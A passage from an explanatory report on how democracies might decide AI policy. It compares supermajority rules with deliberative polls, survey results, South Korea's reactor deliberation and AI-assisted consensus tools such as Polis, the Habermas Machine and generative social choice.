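A better rule would require a larger majority for the step that is harder to undo, whichever side proposes it. A simple majority could then impose a two-year pause that ended automatically, but permission to publish a dangerous model would need two thirds. Parliament could also require two simple majorities some time apart. Sweden does this for constitutional amendments, with an election between the votes. Voting twice guards against a one-day majority as narrow as Austria's without letting 34% of voters block the rest forever.

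The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence appears to follow this principle. One of its conditions for lifting the ban is "strong public buy-in", so proceeding would take something like a supermajority. But the statement doesn't specify a figure, who would measure support, or what question they would ask. Support of 60% for building superintelligence would probably be enough if "strong" means a clear majority in several polls, but not if it means two thirds.

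The statement also doesn't specify how much support the ban itself needs. If it also needs two thirds, the institute's 64% falls short. If a simple majority is enough, 51% of voters could impose a ban that 66% of later voters could not lift, much as Austria's 50.47% vote led to a ban that was harder to lift than to impose. Guggenberger and colleagues' principle counts against using a simple majority here, since the losers would find it difficult to reverse the decision. The best defence of a simple majority is that a country can lift a ban after ten years, but might be unable to shut down a superintelligent system once someone had built it.

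### When the delay is irreversible

Defenders of simple majorities can answer that delay has permanent consequences too. If a pause postpones a medicine by a year, the people who die in that year don't benefit when the pause ends. A country that stops while its rivals continue may never catch up. A two-thirds rule for proceeding would let a little over a third of voters impose these losses on everyone else.

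Whether they are right depends on what a delay costs and what people learn from it. Return to the two neighbours who both value faster AI at 10 and a disaster at −100, though she puts the chance of disaster at 5% and he puts it at 15%. Suppose that a year's delay costs 2 and would reveal for certain whether the technology is safe, so that the country could go ahead if it is and stop if it isn't:

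| | Speed up now | Slow down for good | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expects (5%) | 4.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| He expects (15%) | −6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |

Both prefer to wait, although they disagree about speeding up now. She prefers waiting to speeding up as long as the loss from the delay is less than 5, the expected loss from a disaster that the year's research would prevent.

If the loss from delay is 8, perhaps because a rival would take a permanent lead, waiting is worth only 1.5 to her and 0.5 to him. She would now rather speed up, while he would still narrowly prefer to wait. If they learn nothing during the year, they face the same choice as before and have still taken the loss from delay. Supporters of a pause therefore need to say what research it would allow and how the results would end it.

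People disagree about all of these quantities, and a supermajority rule can't settle the disagreement. Whoever requires one side to reach two thirds has already assumed that a mistake by the other side would be easier to live with.

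## Letting citizens learn and discuss before they answer

Some people disagree about AI because they have heard different evidence, or none, and no voting rule can change that. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a random sample, give its members evidence and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this approach in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the method is meant to reveal what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply.

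### How a deliberative poll works

1. The organisers draw a random sample and ask its members for their opinions. For America in One Room, a 2019 event on five areas of US policy, NORC recruited 526 registered voters through a random sample of home addresses, according to *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026).
2. They send everyone a briefing with arguments for and against each policy.
3. The participants meet, usually for a weekend, and talk in small groups chosen at random. A moderator makes sure that nobody dominates and doesn't push the group towards agreement.
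4. Each group prepares questions for a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.
5. The participants answer the original questions again. The group doesn't have to reach a verdict.

Some organisers also survey a control group that doesn't take part. Suppose support for licensing large AI models rises from 50% to 62% among participants. If it rises from 50% to 57% in the control group, perhaps because of an AI accident in the news, the deliberation probably accounts for five of the 12 points.

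The method should help most when people would otherwise make up an opinion on the spot. It also lets them pool what they know. In the earlier example of two inspectors who each found one failed safeguard, both would have learned from a short conversation that a disaster was certain. Framing effects should shrink too, because someone who has spent a weekend considering a policy relies less on the question's wording to understand the policy.

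But somebody still has to decide which country or town to sample, which options to list and how to count the answers. Discussion can't make people with opposed values want the same thing, and the second survey doesn't measure what each person has at stake any better than the first. A bad briefing can also mislead every participant, and a larger sample won't correct that error.

### Discussion and majority cycles

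Majority cycles can't occur when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged on one line so that everyone ranks options lower the further they are, in either direction, from their favorite. Real groups rarely fit this pattern perfectly, so *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) measured how close groups came to it before and after deliberating. The measure was the largest share of people whose rankings all fit the same line.

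In the earlier electorate, majorities formed a cycle among Stop, Slow and Race. Of its 100 voters, 68 fit a line with Slow in the middle, 67 fit one with Stop in the middle and 65 fit one with Race in the middle, so its score is 0.68. The lowest possible score with three options and no ties is two thirds, which means this electorate is almost as far from a common line as possible. The minimum falls to one third with four options and 2/15 with five.

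List and colleagues had suitable rankings from nine deliberative polls, covering 13 issues:

| Issue | Options | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property-tax revenue around New Haven, Connecticut | 4 | 0.515 | 0.803 | +0.288 |
| Electricity policies, average of six Texas polls | 4 | 0.481 | 0.598 | +0.117 |
| Electricity goals, average of three of those polls | 4 or 5 | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.116 |
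| New Haven's airport | 3 | 0.773 | 0.811 | +0.038 |
| Changes to the British monarchy | 3 | 0.651 | 0.647 | −0.004 |
| Australia's head of state | 3 | 0.828 | 0.776 | −0.052 |

Across the 13 issues, an average of 10.1 more people in every hundred fitted a common line after deliberating. The largest rise was on sharing tax revenue, from 68 of 132 participants to 106. Few of them had thought about the issue before, and its options fall into a natural order: full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives, and compulsory sharing. On the three issues that had already received much public attention, the average change was close to zero.

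Learning seems to explain part of the effect. The score rose by 0.147 among participants who did well on a factual quiz at the end, but by only 0.052 among the others. The New Haven organisers had half of their participants discuss the airport first and the other half discuss taxes first. In both halves, most or all of the rise on taxes came while participants were discussing taxes, so it did not come only from reading the news before the event.

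These results are weaker evidence against cycles than they first appear. All 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before anyone deliberated, so discussion did not remove a cycle in any of them. Discussion did change the winner on eight issues. In one Texas poll, the share of people whose first choice was new wind or solar plants fell from 69% to 29%, while the share choosing energy conservation rose from 17% to 51%. First choices became more evenly spread on nine of the 13 issues, so participants did not generally converge on one favourite, even though more of them came to see the options as lying along the same line.

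Using computer simulations, Rafiee Rad and Roy found in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) that deliberation tended to create inconsistent group preferences, instead of removing them, when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

Partial persuasion could create a cycle. In the report's first Stop, Slow and Race electorate, only 11 Race supporters had to rank Slow last for this to happen. Supporters of Stop could convince them that a slowdown is the worst option, even if they still preferred Race.

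Simulations can show that such an outcome is possible, but not how often real people behave this way, so results from actual polls should count for more. The polls also contain weak evidence of the same problem. On the three prominent issues, the score fell by an average of 0.106 among participants who did poorly on the quiz. People may hold most firmly to their opinions on issues they have already heard a lot about.

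How fast AI should develop is now often in the news, but few people have thought about liability rules or licences for large models. Discussion would probably do more to organise opinion on these narrower policies than on the general question, especially if the options run from loose to strict.

### Pressure within the group

A common worry about discussion is that people change their answers to please the group, or because confident speakers wear them down. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for three signs of this in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue:

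- The opinions within a group move closer together.
- The group's average moves further towards whichever extreme it already leaned to.
- The group's average moves towards the original views of its men, or of its better-educated or richer members.

None of these effects was strong or routine. Opinions within groups converged very slightly, and the averages tended, if anything, to move away from the extremes and from the views of the advantaged members.

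Fishkin co-wrote the paper, so he was evaluating his own method, but the sample is large and the definitions are clear. A more serious limitation is that the findings apply only to discussions organised this way. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie asked small groups from liberal Boulder and, separately, from conservative Colorado Springs to discuss topics such as a climate treaty and try to agree. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Mixed groups, a moderator and no need to reach a verdict therefore seem to matter a great deal, and an online forum where people choose their own company has none of these.

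### Stanford's deliberation on AI policies

In October 2025, Fishkin's group at Stanford University held a deliberative poll on regulating AI. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab compared 202 participants from across the US with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67.

The proposals came from the Consumer AI Act that Colorado passed in 2024. The act covers software that makes or informs decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets an apartment, but not systems that generate text or images. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and how to divide legal responsibility between the companies that develop the software and those that use it.

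The control groups make this a stronger design than a simple before-and-after survey, but the samples are small. If support for a proposal is near 50%, the national participants and their control group must differ by about nine points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the Colorado groups by about 18. These figures assume simple random samples and a comparison made only at the end. Tracking the same people over time gives somewhat more precision, but the Colorado sample is still too small to detect anything but large effects.

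The choice of topic is a bigger limitation for anyone looking for a national position on AI. A participant could support every consumer protection in the act and still want AI development to speed up, slow down or stop. Participants deliberated about one kind of rule, so the results don't support either side in the debate over the pace of AI.

Stanford's other deliberations on AI have a similar gap. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers a forum about chatbots that the lab ran with Meta. The forum had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US, according to Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab. In November 2025, another 503 people from the US and India discussed AI agents at a forum involving six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, writes in *Let the Public Govern AI*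 (2025) that participants in the Meta forums were open to various uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed. That helps a company design a product, but a company that sells AI agents has little reason to ask the public whether it should build them.

### Briefing people without bringing them together

A cheaper method is to put the briefing and the arguments into an ordinary online survey. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did this with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*. The Program first explained what AI does, its benefits and the concerns about it, then described a proposal to make AI programs pass tests before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as granting loans or approving medical treatment.

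Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it. The most popular arguments in favour were that companies cut corners in the race to market and that errors by AI programs had already caused widespread harm. Each convinced 84% of respondents. The most popular argument against, that federal officials would build their own biases into the tests, convinced 69%. At the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

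This is much better than the two one-sided polls on California's Senate Bill 1047, because supporters had to read the case against before they answered. In the first pair of arguments, 83% found the one in favour convincing and 60% found the one against convincing, so at least 43% found both convincing. The 79% support among people who had read the drawbacks is therefore strong evidence that most Americans want such tests.

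The design has some weaknesses. The briefing compared the tests to those for new drugs, which is one of the supporters' main arguments. The questionnaire put an argument in favour first in every pair. Respondents came from opt-in panels, had about 20 minutes, and couldn't discuss the proposal with anyone or question an expert. The Program didn't ask their opinion of the proposal before the briefing, so the results can't show whether reading the arguments changed anyone's mind.

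In February 2026 the Program surveyed 2,509 adults nationally, and in May and June it surveyed 19,564 more in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) gives the national results on AI:

| Proposal | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video and audio) | 86% | 88% | 89% |
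| Create a federal agency for AI | 80% | 85% | 79% |
| Ban AI weapons that fire without a direct human command, by treaty | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| Test new AI programs that make important decisions | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Regulate large-scale AI by international treaty | 77% | 82% | 78% |
| Audit such programs already in use | 74% | 77% | 73% |

The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports agreement between the parties on 106 policies across 14 topics, but the Program picked these policies because earlier surveys had found majorities of both parties in favour of them. Suppose a pollster asks about 300 policies and finds that the parties agree on 100. If the next survey includes only those 100, nearly every result will show agreement again, even though the parties disagree about the other 200. The Program's director concludes that there is far more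 common ground among Americans than in Congress, but selecting the questions this way makes the comparison unfair to Congress, which can't limit itself to policies that both parties already like.

The 2026 results still measure support for each policy on the list, and they show that agreement on AI rules held up over time and in nearly all of the competitive states and districts. The Program describes the briefings and opposing arguments as part of the earlier surveys that supplied the questions. Support for testing was 79% in 2025 and 78% in 2026. If people in 2026 answered without the briefings and arguments, this suggests that the arguments make little difference on this proposal.

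### The reactors that South Korea decided to finish

South Korea used a deliberative poll to decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Moon Jae-in became president in May 2017 after promising to scrap them, but they were nearly 30% complete and cancelling them would have been expensive. His government suspended construction, set up an independent committee to organise a deliberation, and promised to respect the outcome.

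The committee surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and chose 500 of them to match the population in age, sex and opinion on the reactors. The 500 spent a month studying material from both sides, and 471 completed a three-day meeting in October. The committee had said in advance that it wouldn't simply declare the larger side the winner if the gap was within the margin of error. This rule breaks May's condition that one extra vote should settle a tie, but few people would object to the rule in a sample of 471.

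| | Finish the reactors | Cancel them | Undecided | Finish, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Start of the final meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| End of the final meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |
| End, with no "undecided" answer | 59.5% | 40.5% | – | 59.5% |

The last column hardly changes, even though support for finishing the reactors rose by 23 points. People who were undecided at first split in roughly the same proportion as everyone else, so the rise doesn't show that the deliberation turned opinion around. A poll that left them out would have predicted the final result to within three points.

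The exercise still showed how the undecided would split, which nobody could have known beforehand. Totals can also stay similar even when people change their minds in both directions. Among participants in their twenties, support for finishing the reactors rose from less than a fifth to more than half.

The government accepted the result within days and resumed construction, contrary to the president's promise. The question suited the method unusually well because it concerned two specific reactors and had two possible answers, either of which officials could act on immediately.

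The committee also asked about nuclear power in general, and 53% wanted South Korea to reduce it. The government cited this when it went ahead with its plan to phase nuclear power out, although critics complained that the committee's task had been to decide on two reactors. The next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, abandoned the phase-out after taking office in 2022, as Sweden had abandoned its own, but the decision on the two reactors lasted.

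### Software that looks for shared statements

Bringing hundreds of people together takes time and money. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI Mediation for Deliberation* points out that an ordinary poll, on the other hand, usually covers few judgments and gives people no chance to discuss different points of view. Several groups have built software to address both problems.

In Polis, an open-source tool, people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. They can't reply to each other, which removes much of the temptation to argue. The software groups people who vote alike and searches for statements with support in every group.

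Polis can produce a different winner from a majority vote. Suppose 80 people form one cluster and 20 form another. One statement has 90% support in the large cluster and 10% in the small one, or 74% overall. A second has 65% support in both. The first is more popular, but Polis would rank the second higher because neither cluster rejects it.

Statements that almost everyone supports tend to require little sacrifice. *Polis Deliberation Mirror* presents a March 2026 exercise in which 62 people voted on 20 statements about AI. The most popular statement was that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, with 94% support overall and 88% in the least supportive cluster. At a citizens' assembly in Utah in September 2026, 40 residents wrote ten recommendations on AI and data centres. Of those mentioned in KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026), the most popular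 was a website with information about AI policies and upcoming votes, which 95% supported. A government could adopt both ideas and still not know whether to slow AI down.

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public then revised the draft, and the public voted on it.

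Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024, writes a joint statement for a small group. Each person first types an opinion. A language model drafts several statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses Schulze's rule, one of the clone-resistant methods, to combine the predicted rankings, and shows the group the leading drafts. Members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. In tests, British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

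A machine that is good at finding acceptable wording may choose words that people understand differently. "AI development should proceed with proper safeguards" might satisfy both someone who wants a ban until scientists can prove AI is safe and someone who thinks the present rules are enough. A company that builds advanced AI would also have a conflict of interest if it supplied the software that words the public's view of whether to build it.

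### Five statements instead of one

Sara Fish and colleagues introduced *generative social choice* in 2023. It produces a *slate*, a short list of statements that together represent the range of opinion, rather than a single statement.

To make a slate of five statements for 100 people, a language model first writes the statement that some group of 20 would support most strongly, judging each group by its least enthusiastic member. The software assigns the statement to those 20, then repeats the process with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

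If the model wrote statements and predicted people's ratings perfectly, this procedure would guarantee that in any group of 20 people who all rate the same statement highly, at least one is assigned a statement they rate highly. Suppose 20 people would all give "pause AI until a treaty is in force" at least eight out of ten. When the software first assigns one of them to a statement, all 20 are still available, so it could have chosen the pause statement. If it chose another, everyone assigned to that one must rate it at least eight. Either way, at least one of the 20 gets a statement they rate eight or higher.

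Real language models are imperfect, so Fish and colleagues tested the method on opinions about how much chatbots should adapt to individual users. They reported that 93 out of 100 people felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements.

For AI policy, a slate would often be more accurate than a single national position. If 60% of citizens want licensing, 20% want a pause and 20% want development to continue at full speed, a slate of five statements could have three about different kinds of licensing and one for each of the other groups. A minister could see that most people want some form of licensing, but also what those people disagree about and how many others reject licensing. A joint statement would probably leave out the two smaller groups' views or describe them vaguely.

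But a slate doesn't settle what the minister should do. The minister can't both pause and go at full speed, and choosing between them by how many people hold each view brings back the old questions about voting rules and thresholds. Someone also has to choose the number of statements. A united group of 15 in every 100 is guaranteed a statement on a slate of ten, but not on a slate of five.

### Whether the results should bind a government

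Some researchers argued in 2025 that the output of such tools should guide governments but not bind them. The main reason is accountability. Voters can remove a minister who makes a bad decision about AI, but they can't remove a random sample of citizens, and they have even less control over a language model that generated the wording.

A binding result could also overrule a public that hasn't deliberated. In October 1999, Australians took part in a deliberative poll on replacing the Queen as head of state with a president appointed by parliament. Among participants with a first choice in List and colleagues' data, the share who put this option first rose from 21% before deliberation to 64% after. Two weeks later, 55% of voters rejected it in a national referendum. The poll's participants knew more, but the other voters had not agreed to be represented by them.

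The opposite danger is that a government ignores advice it dislikes. Siu argues that voluntary experiments aren't enough and wants public deliberation to become a regular part of governing technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that any democratic gains from AI tools will remain partial and fragile without difficult work on the human side of such processes.

South Korea's government dealt with this by committing in advance to accept the result. Another option is to have a citizens' assembly shape the proposal and let voters decide. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the recommendations of a randomly selected assembly went to a public vote, a first in American history according to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. An assembly on AI could likewise draw up the options for voters, including how long a pause would last and what would end it.
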